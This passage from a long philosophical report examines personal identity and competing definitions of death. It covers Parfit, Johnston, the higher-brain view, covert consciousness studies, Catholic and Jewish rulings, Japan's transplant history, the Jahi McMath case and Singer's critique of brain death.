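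It is hard to say that he has not survived, because he would have survived if either half of his brain had been transplanted alone. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. It is also hard to say that he is only one of the two resulting people, because they are exactly alike and nothing could make him one rather than the other. He might be both, one person with two bodies and a divided mind, but two people who live at opposite ends of the earth and may not recognise each other when they meet are too separate to count as one person. Parfit did not find the idea of a divided mind absurd. He imagined disconnecting the two halves of his brain during a mathematics exam, trying a different method with each, and then reuniting them to write out the better answer.

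Parfit concluded that the question of identity need not have an answer, just as there need not be an answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. More importantly, he argued that the man doesn't need an answer, because his relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. The only difference is that there are two of them. The operation is like a drug that doubles a person's lifespan, except that the extra years run side by side, and that difference is no reason to regard it as death. Parfit therefore held that identity is not what matters, though it usually coincides with what matters because people do not in fact divide.

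This, too, is rebinding. Parfit said that we should take the importance we attach to a judgment of identity and attach it directly to the psychological relation beneath. He knew this had uncomfortable results. Identity is all or nothing, but connectedness has degrees, because memories fade, plans change and characters alter. He imagined beings who live like us but reproduce by dividing. One of them would be as close to its immediate successors as a person is to himself tomorrow, and as distant from a remote one as a person is from his great-great-grandson. He suggested that the belief in an all-or-nothing self makes people more depressed about ageing and death. (Tibetan monks who reject such a self nevertheless turned out, in a later experiment, to fear death more than others did.)

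The argument depends on its first step, that a person goes where his brain goes. Parfit assumed this and said that people could disagree without being mistaken, but would need a different example. A reader who thinks he is a living body will reject this step, and an argument that assumes he is wrong cannot refute him.

### Johnston: concern without a theory

Mark Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and reductionism*, offered a different way to keep people's values without the soul. He agreed that there is no separate soul but denied that ordinary concerns had ever depended on one. He held that boundaries that match our deepest practical concerns, and survive criticism, are as "deep" as anything can be. Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, sets out the argument more fully. People care about themselves, their friends and their families for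 their own sakes. These attitudes support one another and are reasonable unless someone gives a specific reason to doubt one of them. A woman cares about her future because it will be hers, without first having to establish that she has a soul.

Johnston tested this by imagining a machine that makes perfect copies of astronauts for a one-way mission. The machine leaves the original astronaut slightly confused and forgetful, so the copy's mind is more like the astronaut's earlier mind than the original's now is. If only psychological relations mattered, the astronaut should want to go on the mission himself and let the copy stay on earth. Most people would want to stay and send the copy. If the astronaut were a friend, someone who kept the copy and sent the friend away would seem to have misunderstood friendship.

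A supporter of Parfit could reply that both the original and the copy are so strongly connected to the earlier astronaut that the small difference hardly matters. But then the choice would hardly matter either, and it seems to matter. The case is good evidence that people care about particular individuals and not only about minds of a certain kind. It is weaker evidence that they are right to do so, since the attachment might be a habit formed in a world without copying machines.

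Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, reconstructs a more abstract side of the dispute. Parfit had argued that identity consists in facts about bodies and minds, and that when one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. Johnston replied that everything may consist in facts about particles, which do not matter in themselves, so by the same reasoning nothing would matter. Yet a painting can be valuable even though its specks of paint are not. Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, accepted this and limited his principle to cases where the connection is purely conceptual. For example, someone who knows that a few trees stand close together on a hill learns nothing new on hearing that there is a copse there. Johnston answered that facts about persons are different, because it took evidence to show that persons have no souls. Hidalgo thinks Johnston won this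 exchange, though he defends a more radical Buddhist version of Parfit's view. However, Parfit's conclusion survives without the disputed principle, because the division case does not need it.

Johnston's view is more persuasive as an account of everyday life. The history of vital force supports it, because people went on valuing animals after biologists dropped the theory. But his advice doesn't help when people disagree about whether a patient is still the same person. Bělohrad gives the example of someone with early dementia who is deciding whether to sign an instruction about her later treatment. Telling her to care about the later patient "because it will be you" assumes what she is unsure of. Similarly, a husband whose wife will never wake may be sure that he should care about her for her own sake, but not know whether the patient in the bed is still her.

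### Two deaths

"Without consciousness there is no person," Locke wrote, and if a thing could be a person without it, he argued, so could a carcass. The higher-brain view applies this to death. It holds that people die when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness, even if the brain stem still works and the body breathes by itself. Sleep does not count as death on this view because a sleeping person keeps that capacity.

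Robert Veatch defended a view of this kind in *The Whole-Brain-Oriented Concept of Death* (1975). He asked which loss is so important that others should stop treating someone as a living member of the human community. He thought the loss of breathing or reflexes was not important enough, since machines could replace breathing and nobody values reflexes for their own sake. He settled on the loss of the capacity for experience and for contact with others, a capacity he later described as an embodied capacity for consciousness. His view does not require memory, so a woman who was awake but had lost every memory would still be alive.

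In *Brain Death and Personal Identity* (1980), Michael Green and Daniel Wikler wanted an argument that did not depend on what anyone valued, so they started from the identity of a particular patient, Jones. If surgeons moved Jones's working brain into another body, Jones would go with it, and the body left behind would not be Jones even if a machine kept it alive. Being Jones therefore depends on mental continuity and the brain processes that sustain it. When those processes have stopped for good, nothing left in the hospital bed is Jones, so he no longer exists and is dead.

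The last step is less secure than it looks because, as Parfit observed, a man might lose his identity by dividing into two people, which is not the same as dying. But this exception does not apply to a permanently unconscious patient, who has no successor with any of his memories or intentions. He has lost everything that Parfit thought important, as well as his identity, which Parfit did not.

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), accepted that two things can die. A person ceases to exist when the brain can no longer produce consciousness, and the organism dies when its parts stop working together. He supported the distinction with the case of conjoined twins who have two heads but share most of a body. The twins are plainly two people. If there is only one organism, they cannot both be identical to it, and it would be odd to say that only one of them is. Olson (2015) attributes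 a similar view to Parfit, who came to hold that each of us is the part of a human being that thinks.

McMahan's distinction removes several problems that troubled the defenders of integration. He can accept all of Shewmon's findings about T.K., whose body grew for twenty years after meningitis destroyed his brain, because he can say that the boy died at four while his organism lived on. A paralysed patient with a severed spinal cord is alive because he is conscious, regardless of how much his brain regulates his organs. A hypothalamus that still releases hormones makes no difference, because controlling the body's water is not a form of awareness. On this account, the law has usually been right to treat brain-dead patients as dead, but for the wrong reason.

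A thought experiment in Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) further supports the view. Nagel suggested that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later without any awakening. If so, the extra twenty years of heartbeat and digestion are worth nothing to the person. This is strong evidence about what makes life valuable to the one who lives it, but weaker evidence about death, because someone can think that a life has lost all its value to the patient and still believe that the patient is alive. Veatch connects the two by treating death as the loss of what matters. McMahan connects them by denying that the patient is the organism, so his argument depends mainly on the claim that we are not organisms.

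### The body nobody would bury

Doctors weaned Karen Ann Quinlan off her ventilator after the 1976 court ruling, and she kept breathing until she died of pneumonia in 1985. Her family visited her, and her parents never asked anyone to stop the tube feeding. If the higher-brain view is correct and she had lost the capacity for consciousness, she had already been dead for about ten years by then. Opponents of this view point out that nobody would have buried her during that time.

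Supporters reply that people do not bury brain-dead patients while their hearts are beating either. Doctors turn off the ventilator first, perhaps out of decency rather than doubt that the patient is dead. But a body that breathes on its own has no ventilator to turn off. To stop it, someone must withhold food and water, which takes days or weeks, or give a lethal injection. Green and Wikler's argument implies that the injection could not kill Jones, because Jones is already gone. McMahan would say that it kills an organism but takes nothing from anybody. Most people would find giving the injection far harder than disconnecting a ventilator.

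This reluctance could mean that people value the living body itself. It could also be a response to signs that have nearly always meant someone was there, since a vegetative patient opens her eyes, sleeps and wakes, and sometimes appears to smile. The objection shows that a law based on the higher-brain view would demand much more of families and nurses than present law does. But it doesn't show that the person is still alive, because people are also careful about how they treat corpses. No country has adopted the higher-brain view as its legal standard.

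### Where memory fades first

Dementia is a harder problem. A patient in its last stage may not know her children, remember her life or form a plan. By Locke's definition, which requires reason and reflection, she may no longer be a person. If death is the end of the person, she might be dead while sitting in a chair and enjoying a song.

Veatch and McMahan avoid this result by requiring only consciousness. The difference between their criterion and Locke's is clearest when both are compared with current American law.

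| Patient | Current American law | Higher-brain view | If death were the loss of memory and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, paralysed by a high spinal injury | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Late dementia, awake and able to feel | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| Breathing, but permanently unconscious | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Whole brain stopped, heart beating on a ventilator | Dead | Dead | Dead |

None of these philosophers proposes the standard in the last column, which would also exclude newborn babies, a problem that also arises in arguments about when a life begins to count. But much of the support for the higher-brain view comes from cases about memory and character, such as the prince in the cobbler's body, while its criterion requires neither. Its defenders need a separate reason for requiring only bare consciousness.

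On McMahan's view, a patient who can feel pain or pleasure still has a mind that things can go well or badly for, and enough of the same brain survives to make it the same mind. Green and Wikler have more trouble with such a patient, because the psychological continuity they rely on may wear away before consciousness does. Parfit's connectedness also wears away, and does so by degrees, so it doesn't give a definite date of death.

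The soul had seemed to support every moral claim about a person, but each of its replacements supports only some of them. Accountability now depends on memory and reason, as Locke thought it should, while protection from harm depends on the capacity to feel. A woman with late dementia can no longer answer for a crime she committed at thirty, and punishing her would be pointless or cruel. She can still suffer, so hurting her is wrong for the same reason as before. The higher-brain view therefore would not lead to counting dementia patients as dead, though some people fear it would. They have better grounds to worry about how lawyers and hospitals might use the word "person", since its most famous definition would exclude those patients.

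### Minds that doctors missed

A doctor who accepts the higher-brain view still has to find out whether a patient can be conscious. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a 23-year-old woman, who had shown no sign of awareness for five months after a car crash, to imagine playing tennis. A brain scanner recorded activity in the same region that healthy volunteers use for the task. When they asked her to imagine walking through her house, the activity moved to other regions, as it did in the volunteers.

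Yelena Bodien and colleagues looked for the same ability on a larger scale in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024). They studied 353 patients at six centres in several countries, using brain scans, EEGs or both. They gave the patients tasks such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and checked whether brain activity rose and fell in step with the instructions. Of the 241 patients who could not follow any command at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed instructions in this way. Compared with the other 181, these patients were more often young, injured by a blow to the head, and tested long after the injury.

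We can't conclude from this that a quarter of vegetative patients are conscious, because some of the 241 were in a minimally conscious state and had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The patients also weren't a random sample, since specialist centres had chosen to study them. But the tests also missed many conscious people. Of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43, or 38 per cent, also did so on a scan or EEG. A patient may fall asleep, fail to understand the words or lose track of a task that lasts several minutes, so a negative result is poor evidence that the patient is unconscious.

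The patients in this study had not met the criteria for brain death, and the findings give no reason to think that brain-dead patients are aware. But the findings raise a serious problem for the higher-brain view, which needs a criterion for death and a way to test for it. Doctors could look for destruction of the brain tissue that consciousness requires, but scientists disagree about which tissue that is. In 1999 Shewmon and colleagues described four children born with almost no cerebral cortex, the layer that many doctors had thought indispensable. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and had favourite music. Predictions that a patient will never regain consciousness are also uncertain. In 2018 the American Academy of Neurology advised doctors to call a vegetative state "chronic" instead of "permanent", because some patients recover awareness late.

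The same discoveries support the higher-brain view as a definition. Families and doctors were shaken to learn that silent patients might be listening. They would not have reacted this way to news that the patients' livers were working better than expected. They wanted to know whether anyone was there, and the answer changed how they thought the patients should be treated.

On 30 July 2025 three doctors, Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith, proposed in the New York Times that the legal definition of brain death should include irreversibly comatose patients on life support. Their article, *Donor Organs Are Too Rare. We Need a New Definition of Death*, argued that this would let surgeons obtain more and healthier organs from people who had agreed to donate. It also argued that the functions that matter most to life are consciousness, memory, intention and desire, so a person has ceased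 to exist once these are permanently lost, even if the body remains.

The first reason has the same defect as the Harvard committee's remarks about hospital beds. The second is the higher-brain view, which deserves an answer regardless of what surgeons need. The proposal also revived the Harvard committee's phrase "irreversible coma" but widened it to cover patients whose brain stems still worked. Some of these patients might breathe if a doctor removed the ventilator.

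Critics accused the three doctors of reclassifying living patients as dead in order to take their organs. The accusation was more damaging because, nine days earlier, the US health department had published an investigation of an organ procurement organisation serving Kentucky. Investigators reviewed 351 cases in which staff had begun planning a donation that never took place, and found problems in 103. Some patients had shown signs of awareness while preparations continued. The patients in these cases had not met any definition of death, so the cases are not evidence against the higher-brain view itself. But they show how easily a hospital can misjudge a patient it expects to die.

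Bouchut's critics could check a declaration of death by waiting. This was impossible under the doctors' proposal, because once a surgeon had removed the heart of a patient in a supposedly irreversible coma, nobody could find out whether the patient would have woken.

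## The view that a body with a beating heart is still alive

On New Year's Day 1968, four weeks after the first heart transplant, 24-year-old Clive Haupt had a brain haemorrhage at a family picnic. That night the transplant team at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town asked his physician, Raymond Hoffenberg, to pronounce him dead. Hoffenberg was troubled that Haupt's heart was still beating, and he refused. "God, Bill, what sort of heart are you going to give us?" one of the surgeons asked. Hoffenberg agreed the next morning. Bishop Joseph Strickland and Joseph Eble, a radiologist, tell this story in Catholic World Report's *Brain Death* and argue that surgeons needed a new definition of death because a heart soon becomes useless once it stops.

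Hoffenberg hesitated because he shared the concept of death that the Arkansas court applied to Lucy Smith, under which a person whose blood still circulates is alive. Some philosophers, doctors and religious authorities hold this concept today. They agree with Bernat and colleagues (1981) that the meaning of "death" never changed, but they conclude that the ventilated patient is alive.

They mainly argue that doctors have learned a great deal about these patients, but nothing that contradicts the older concept. The evidence from Schwab and the pathologists shows that the prognosis is hopeless, but a patient with a hopeless prognosis is still alive. The older concept even covered the ventilator, since everyone already counted a polio patient in an iron lung as living. On this view, the two maps in the toy example never had equal standing, because people had an explicit rule about breath and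 pulse, whereas Bernat and colleagues had to infer one about the brain.

According to the German philosopher Robert Spaemann in *Is Brain Death the Death of a Human Being*, physicians used to confirm what relatives could see for themselves. Physicians made fewer mistakes, but both were looking for the same thing. After 1968, a doctor could tell a family that the warm body in front of them, its chest rising and falling, was a corpse. Old stories of premature burial suggest that ordinary perception is not a very safe guide, but those mistakes came to light when the supposed corpse moved, and nothing comparable has shown families to be wrong about a ventilated patient.

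Spaemann also thought it contradictory to keep a dying person alive for the sake of living organs while declaring the person dead so that removing the organs would not be killing. This argument is less convincing, because Bernat and colleagues had already pointed out that living cells can remain in a dead organism, and living organs might too.

### Jonas and the benefit of the doubt

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, criticised the Harvard report within weeks of its publication and developed his objections in a 1970 essay, *Against the Stream*. If treatment could achieve nothing except a permanent coma, he thought doctors should stop it, including the ventilator, and let the patient die, but "let him die all the way." He objected to declaring the patient dead and then leaving the ventilator on so that surgeons could use the body.

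Jonas argued that nobody knows exactly where the border between life and death lies, and that a committee can't find out by adopting a definition. A body that still circulates blood and regulates itself may be alive, even if only barely. If it is, surgeons who remove its organs are killing a patient who cannot object. Jonas thought this mistake so much worse than waiting for a dead patient's heart to stop, and losing some organs that might have helped other people, that doctors should lean towards treating the patient as alive.

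Jonas also asked what would follow if the body were a corpse. Doctors would then have no reason to turn off the ventilator after taking the organs they needed that day. They could keep the body for months as a source of fresh organs, blood and hormones, or use it to test drugs. Most people who accept brain death would find this repugnant, and Jonas took such reactions seriously. These reactions don't settle whether the body is alive, though, since people also object to using ordinary corpses in degrading ways.

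Jonas suspected that the new definition came partly from the old idea of a soul separate from the body, with the brain now in the soul's place. He argued that a person's body belongs to that person as much as the brain does. A man who loves a woman, he said, loves her face and the way she moves, and would not say that he loved her brain. In this report's terms, Jonas was accusing his opponents of rebinding the value of the soul to the wrong thing.

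The benefit of the doubt is a strong argument when the doubt is about a fact. Doctors have missed awareness in many silent patients, so they have good reason to be careful before concluding that a patient has none. But Jonas was willing to assume that the coma was irreversible, and his remaining doubt was about whether such a body counts as alive. No scan or period of observation could remove that doubt, so the presumption in favour of life would never lapse, which in practice would have the same effect as keeping the older concept.

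Waiting also does harm, because people on transplant lists die. Jonas answered that no one has a right to another person's organs and that a duty not to kill outweighs a duty to rescue. Many people would agree if the chance that the donor is alive were substantial. Jonas did not say how small that chance would have to be before a surgeon could ignore it.

### One doctrine of the soul, two conclusions

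Catholic teaching has a rule for doubtful cases, and it defines death as the separation of the soul from the body, a definition no scientist could refute. Since the Council of Vienne in 1312, the Church has taught that the soul is the *form* of the body, as Aquinas had held. A form in this sense makes matter into a thing of a certain kind. The soul is present throughout the body, as a statue's shape is present throughout the bronze, but it also accounts for what the body does, such as growing, sensing and thinking. On this doctrine, the soul is present for exactly as long as the body is a living human body, so evidence about how the body works is also evidence about the soul.

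Eleven years before the Harvard report, Bruno Haid, who ran the anaesthesia department of a surgical clinic in Innsbruck, asked Pius XII about patients who depended on a ventilator. He asked, among other things, whether a priest could still anoint such a patient, whose soul might already have left the body. Pius XII (1957), in *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*, answered that doctors could remove the ventilator because it went beyond the ordinary care a patient was bound to accept. He left it to doctors to define the moment of death and said that religious principles could not settle whether a particular patient had died. If the doubt could not be resolved, doctors should generally presume that the patient was alive, because life is a fundamental right and anyone who says it has been lost must prove it.

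Pius added that human life seemed to continue as long as its "vital functions" did, even with artificial help, but he distinguished these functions from the life of the organs alone. Opponents of brain death can cite his statement about vital functions, and defenders can cite the distinction. He also said that a priest could anoint the patient on the condition that the patient was still able to receive the sacrament. If the soul had gone, the anointing would have no effect and do no harm. A surgeon has no equivalent option, because removing the heart would kill a patient who was still alive.

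*Conclusions of the Working Group* (1985), from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences, described the death of the brain as the true criterion of death. John Paul II (2000) was more cautious in his *Address to the 18th International Congress of the Transplantation Society*. He said that no scientific method could directly identify the soul's departure, but that doctors could recognise biological signs that always follow it. One such sign was the "complete and irreversible cessation of all brain activity", which showed that the organism had lost its capacity for integration. If doctors applied this criterion rigorously, it did "not seem to conflict" with a sound view of the human person. They could then have *moral certainty* of death, the degree of assurance needed to act rightly. He allowed surgeons to take vital organs only with that certainty.

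John Paul kept the old definition of death and accepted a new criterion for it, so the value he attached to human life did not have to change. This looks like an ideal way to avoid an ontological crisis, but it relied on his linking the brain to the soul through integration, and Alan Shewmon had already concluded that this link was false.

Shewmon (1997), in *Recovery from "Brain Death"*, described himself as a double convert, first from atheism and then from the belief that brain death is death. He stopped being an atheist as an eighteen-year-old music student while listening to a recording of Chopin, and later became a Catholic and a neurologist. At first he thought the best argument for brain death also implied that people died when they lost only the cerebral cortex. He gave up that view after meeting conscious children who had almost no cortex. In 1989 he still defended the whole-brain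 criterion before the Pontifical Academy, but he abandoned it three years later because of the evidence about integration described earlier. He concluded that death occurs when damage to many of the body's systems, including the brain, passes a point of no return, perhaps 20 to 30 minutes after the blood stops circulating at normal body temperature.

Shewmon's belief about the soul stayed the same. In a later exchange, he said that he and his critic Nicholas Tonti-Filippini both accepted the teaching of Vienne. Tonti-Filippini had used it in *Death by the Brain Criterion* to defend brain death. He argued that organs can exchange signals without forming a single living body, and that some of the functions Shewmon described were inconsistent with the loss of all brain function. Other Catholics have split the same way. Bishop Michael Olson and the philosopher Jason Eberl wrote that a working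 brain is the material condition for the soul to inform a human body. Strickland and Eble replied that brain-dead bodies heal and grow, and asked what could account for this if not the soul. They also objected that Olson and Eberl's principle would deny a soul to a newly conceived embryo, which has no brain. One could answer that the embryo is on its way to growing a brain while the patient has lost one for good, but this would still mean that an organism can have a human soul before it has a working brain.

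The disagreement is about physiology and what it means, and the doctrine of form cannot resolve it. Under that doctrine, Catholics should look for a unified living body, but it does not specify how much unity is enough.

### The Catholic dispute since 2024

Doubts about brain death also arose in Rome. John Paul II (2005), in *Letter of John Paul II to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, welcomed another study of the "signs of death". In 2008, in a front-page article in the Vatican's semi-official newspaper, the historian Lucetta Scaraffia called for a re-examination of brain death. She noted that Vatican City itself did not use the criterion, according to BioEdge's *Vatican newspaper questions brain-death criteria*. Later that year Benedict XVI told a congress on transplantation, without mentioning the brain, that surgeons could take vital organs only from a corpse and that precaution must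 prevail wherever death was uncertain.

The 2023 American guideline, which allows doctors to declare death while the hypothalamus still works, gave Catholic critics an argument that did not depend on Shewmon's. Eble, Di Camillo and Colosi (2024), in *Catholics United on Brain Death and Organ Donation*, pointed out that John Paul had required the end of *all* brain activity. They cited evidence that half the patients declared brain dead do not develop diabetes insipidus and that up to 84 per cent show no sign of the thyroid deficiency that follows when the hypothalamus fails. They concluded that the usual tests do not give moral certainty and advised most people to refuse to be donors. More than 150 Catholics endorsed the statement, including some who accept that the death of the whole brain is death. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Integrity in the Determination of Brain Death*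 (2024) agreed that Catholics could never accept a standard of partial brain death.

The Catholic Health Association's *Ethical challenges to neurological criteria for death* replied that the Harvard committee had never included the hypothalamus in its criteria. That is true, but it doesn't answer the point about John Paul's wording. *Brain death coverage in Catholic media*, a page by the organ procurement organisation LifeSource, reports a sharper reply from the chair of the US bishops' subcommittee on health care, who wrote that the critics did not represent official teaching and gave grieving families false hope.

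The same argument arose in Poland in September 2026, when the Polish bishops' bioethics experts endorsed transplantation, as DEON.pl reported in *Czy katolik może zostać dawcą organów*. They said that a diagnosis of brain death gives moral certainty. Jacek Norkowski, a Dominican priest and physician, rejected this in an interview published by PCH24.pl as *Śmierć mózgową wymyślono, żeby pobierać organy od pacjentów* (2026). He argued that a pope's authority could not settle a scientific question. He also said that many patients diagnosed with brain death had woken up and returned to active lives, but he did not show that any of them had met the full criteria.

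### Breath and heartbeat in Jewish law

Rabbis debating the same patients have drawn on a passage in the Talmud about a building that collapses on someone on the Sabbath. Rescuers must dig, although Jewish law normally bans such work on that day, and may stop once they know the victim is dead. One opinion is that they should uncover the nose and check for breath, and another is that they should dig as far as the heart. The discussion favours the nose, quoting a verse from Genesis about creatures with the breath of life in their nostrils.

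Many modern authorities conclude that a person who lies motionless and will never breathe again is dead, even on a ventilator, because pushing air into a body isn't the same as breathing. A conscious polio patient is alive because he can respond, so he isn't motionless in the relevant sense. Others follow the medieval commentator Rashi, who explained that rescuers check the nose because life may be detectable there when it isn't at the heart. They take this to mean that breath is only better evidence than the heartbeat, and that a heart known to be beating still shows life.

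In 1986 Israel's Chief Rabbinate took the first side and approved heart transplants. It required doctors to know the cause of the injury, establish that natural breathing had stopped completely, and prove with an objective test that the brain stem had been destroyed. The findings had to persist for at least twelve hours. The rabbinate also wanted a representative on the committee that declared death, but doctors objected. The ruling kept breath as the mark of life and treated the destruction of the brain stem as evidence that breath would not return. John Paul later treated the brain as evidence about the soul in much the same way.

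Two leading authorities in Jerusalem, Shlomo Zalman Auerbach and Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, opposed taking organs while the heart was beating. One of Auerbach's reasons was that brain-dead women had carried pregnancies. He inferred from the Talmud that a fetus could not outlive its mother in the womb, so these women must have been alive. Avraham Steinberg, a physician and rabbi, helped test this on a sheep in 1992. The researchers cut off a pregnant ewe's head, kept the body going on a ventilator and delivered a live lamb by caesarean. In Jewish law a decapitated animal is dead even if it still twitches, so a dead body could evidently support a fetus. Auerbach dropped that argument but still opposed taking the organs, because he doubted that doctors could show that the whole brain had died.

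The experiment is a rare case of evidence changing an argument about the definition of death. It could do so only because both sides already agreed that a headless animal is dead. Someone who identifies life with circulation could conclude instead that the ewe's body was still alive.

Israel's parliament wrote most of the rabbinate's approach into law in 2008 and called the condition "brain-respiratory death". The law requires a confirmatory test with an instrument, and rabbis sit on the committee that accredits doctors to make the diagnosis. If declaring death would conflict with the patient's religion or outlook, the hospital must continue ventilation until the heart stops.

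### Japan

In August 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, in Sapporo. The donor was a student who had nearly drowned, and the eighteen-year-old recipient lived for 83 days. The newspapers celebrated at first. Then other doctors questioned whether the donor had been brain dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart. A group of citizens accused Wada of murder. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence, but no surgeon in Japan transplanted a heart again until 1999.

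By then parliament had passed a 1997 law that let doctors treat a brain-dead patient as dead only for organ donation, and only if the patient had agreed in writing to both the diagnosis and the donation and the family did not object. Two patients in the same condition could differ in legal status because one had signed a card. Children under fifteen could not donate, so some Japanese families took children abroad for heart transplants. Doctors recovered organs from fewer than 90 brain-dead donors in nearly thirteen years. In 2009 parliament revised the law to let families consent if the patient had not refused, and to let children donate. Donations after brain death rose to more than 100 a year by 2023, still a very low rate for a rich country.

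Japanese doctors had the same ventilators and scanners as Americans, and their tests were at least as strict, so ignorance of the science doesn't explain the difference. In *Twice Dead* (2002), the anthropologist Margaret Lock looked for an explanation in people's ideas of what a person is. Many of the Japanese people she studied thought a person was present throughout the body, not only in the brain. They also thought of a person as a member of a family, and of death as a process that relatives took part in. To them, a patient whose brain had died was still a father or a daughter while the body was warm.

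The journalist Kunio Yanagida gave a well-known example in a book about his son, who spent eleven days in this condition after a suicide attempt in 1993. Yanagida sat with him, talked to him, and felt that the body answered. He came to distinguish the death of a stranger from the death of a person one addresses as "you". The family donated the son's kidneys after his heart had stopped.

Lock did not think tradition was the whole explanation. Opinion polls showed a divided public, and the Wada case had taught many people to distrust transplant surgeons. This distrust is hard to separate from beliefs about the body, since a family that suspects the doctors also has reason to wait for a sign it can check. But Yanagida believed the diagnosis that his son's brain was dead, and still thought his son was there to be cared for.

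### New Jersey and Jahi McMath

New Jersey created a religious exemption in 1991, after Orthodox Jews and others had argued that brain death conflicted with their faith. Doctors there may not declare death by brain criteria if they have reason to believe that doing so would violate the patient's personal religious beliefs. They must instead wait for circulation and breathing to stop, and insurers may not refuse to pay because of the patient's beliefs. Other states offer less. California, for example, only requires hospitals to give families a reasonably brief time to gather at the bedside.

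On 9 December 2013 surgeons at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, removed the tonsils and other throat tissue of Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl with sleep apnoea. She bled heavily that evening, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but three days later they declared her brain dead. Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, would not let them turn off the ventilator. The family, who are Black, felt that the staff had ignored their warnings about the bleeding, and had little reason to trust the hospital when it said Jahi was dead. Our Sunday Visitor's *Catholic bioethicists sound urgent alarm about the meaning of brain death* reports that they also acted on their Christian beliefs and had seen her fingers and toes move.

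A judge appointed a child neurologist from Stanford, who examined her and confirmed the diagnosis. The county issued a death certificate. In January 2014 the hospital released her to the coroner, who released her to her mother. A private plane flew her to New Jersey, where a hospital admitted her as a living patient and surgeons inserted breathing and feeding tubes. She later lived in an apartment with her family, where nurses cared for her around the clock. She entered puberty and had three documented menstrual periods.

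Jahi's mother said her daughter sometimes moved a hand or foot when asked, and filmed her doing it. A brain scan in September 2014 showed severe damage but far more surviving tissue than experts expected so long after brain death. Shewmon saw no response when he examined her that December, but after studying dozens of the family's videos he concluded that she was sometimes minimally conscious. He thought the original doctors had applied the tests correctly and the tests themselves had failed, perhaps because her brain had been getting enough blood to survive but too little to function. Sceptics pointed out that the family had chosen what to film and that no independent doctor had seen her obey a command. Nobody repeated the full examination, including the breathing test, in New Jersey.

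The family sued the hospital in California. Her status affected the damages, because only a living patient could claim for the cost of lifelong care. In 2017 a judge ruled that a jury should decide whether she still met the legal standard for death. She died on 22 June 2018 after intestinal surgery, before a trial, and has two death certificates dated four and a half years apart.

Jahi's case is weak support for the older concept, though people often cite it that way. If she could hear her mother and respond, supporters of the higher-brain view would also say that she was alive, and her case would show that the tests can fail. If she could not, she was another long survivor like T.K., and her case does not settle the old disagreement.

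Defenders of the older concept should also be dissatisfied with the New Jersey exemption that protected Jahi, because it makes whether a patient is legally alive depend on her religious beliefs. If Jahi was alive because her heart was beating, then an atheist in the same condition would be alive too, yet doctors could declare the atheist dead.

### An obsolete sign?

Critics say that people who hold this view have mistaken a sign of life for life itself. A heartbeat no longer shows that a patient might wake up. It also isn't necessary for life. Surgeons routinely stop the heart during an operation while a machine circulates the blood, and some patients with artificial pumps have no pulse.

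This is a good objection to anyone who cares about the heart itself, but Shewmon and most other serious defenders care about the living body, which a patient on a heart-lung machine still has. For them, a pulse was always a sign of a working organism. Calling that sign obsolete assumes that it stood for a mind or a functioning brain, which is what the two sides disagree about. The critics also can't attribute the view to ignorance, because Yanagida and Auerbach knew what the neurologists knew.

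The reply shows that science has not refuted the older concept, but defenders of the view still need to explain why the rule against killing protects a body that could go on for years without any possibility of experience. Before ventilators, people never had to decide whether it did. Catholics can say that it does because every living human body has a soul, and Yanagida can say that it does because this body was his son. Someone who shares neither reason may agree that the body is alive and still ask why removing its heart would wrong anyone.

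Precaution isn't a reason to think that a body with a beating heart is alive, and the same caution can cast doubt on other criteria for death. The Catholic Herald's *The Church should reject DCD as death criteria prior to organ harvesting* (2026) extends the doubts to donors declared dead after the heart has stopped, and questions whether a lack of circulation alone gives the certainty that Catholic teaching requires. If even this older criterion, which was supposed to be the safe one, leaves too much doubt, the only sign left is decay, which Winslow recommended in 1740. By the time a body has begun to decay, its organs can't be transplanted.

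## The view that the line between life and death is a choice

Some philosophers and doctors hold that the Harvard committee decided how hospitals could treat patients without brain function and presented its decision as a medical finding. Most of them think the decision was good. But they believe its biological defence has failed and want people to defend it openly as a moral choice.

### Singer's reading of 1968

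Peter Singer, a moral philosopher at Princeton, argued in *Rethinking Life and Death* (1994) that the line between life and death is a choice. According to an NYU summary, the book opens with Trisha Marshall, who was 28 and seventeen weeks pregnant in 1993 when a gunshot to the head left her brain dead. She was legally dead, but her boyfriend and parents wanted the baby to be born, so the hospital supported her body for 100 days, until doctors delivered the child by caesarean.

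Singer thought people had accepted brain death because they assumed it was based on a scientific discovery. In a talk covered by the McGill Reporter's *When ending life makes sense*, he pointed out that the Harvard committee had cited no new discovery. It had given practical reasons, such as the need for organs, and he said its members had disguised what they were doing. He also said the developed world had adopted brain death without controversy, but it was controversial in Japan.

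Singer attributed the disguise to a conflict between two beliefs. Most people held that killing an innocent human being is always wrong, but few saw any point in keeping permanently unconscious patients alive. By calling some of these patients dead, doctors could act on the second belief without openly giving up the first. In *Presidential Address*, Singer called this an implicit abandonment of the traditional ethic. He saw a more decisive break in 1993, when the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop feeding Anthony Bland, a young man in a vegetative state who everyone agreed was alive. He expected that once people had absorbed that ruling, they would no longer need the concept of brain death.

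The committee's files support part of this account, since the dean had asked for milder wording about organs. Beecher doesn't seem to have thought he had discovered what death is. Clinton recounts that in 1970 Beecher said "only a very bold man" would attempt to define it, and treated the criteria as a separate, technical problem. He said so publicly, so "disguise" is a harsh word for his part in it. The evidence of concealment is stronger for the President's Commission. Daniel Wikler had disputed the standard view of brain death in print before he worked on the Commission's report, and Harvard Medicine (2016) describes how colleagues urged him to reconsider, warning that he might otherwise alarm the public.

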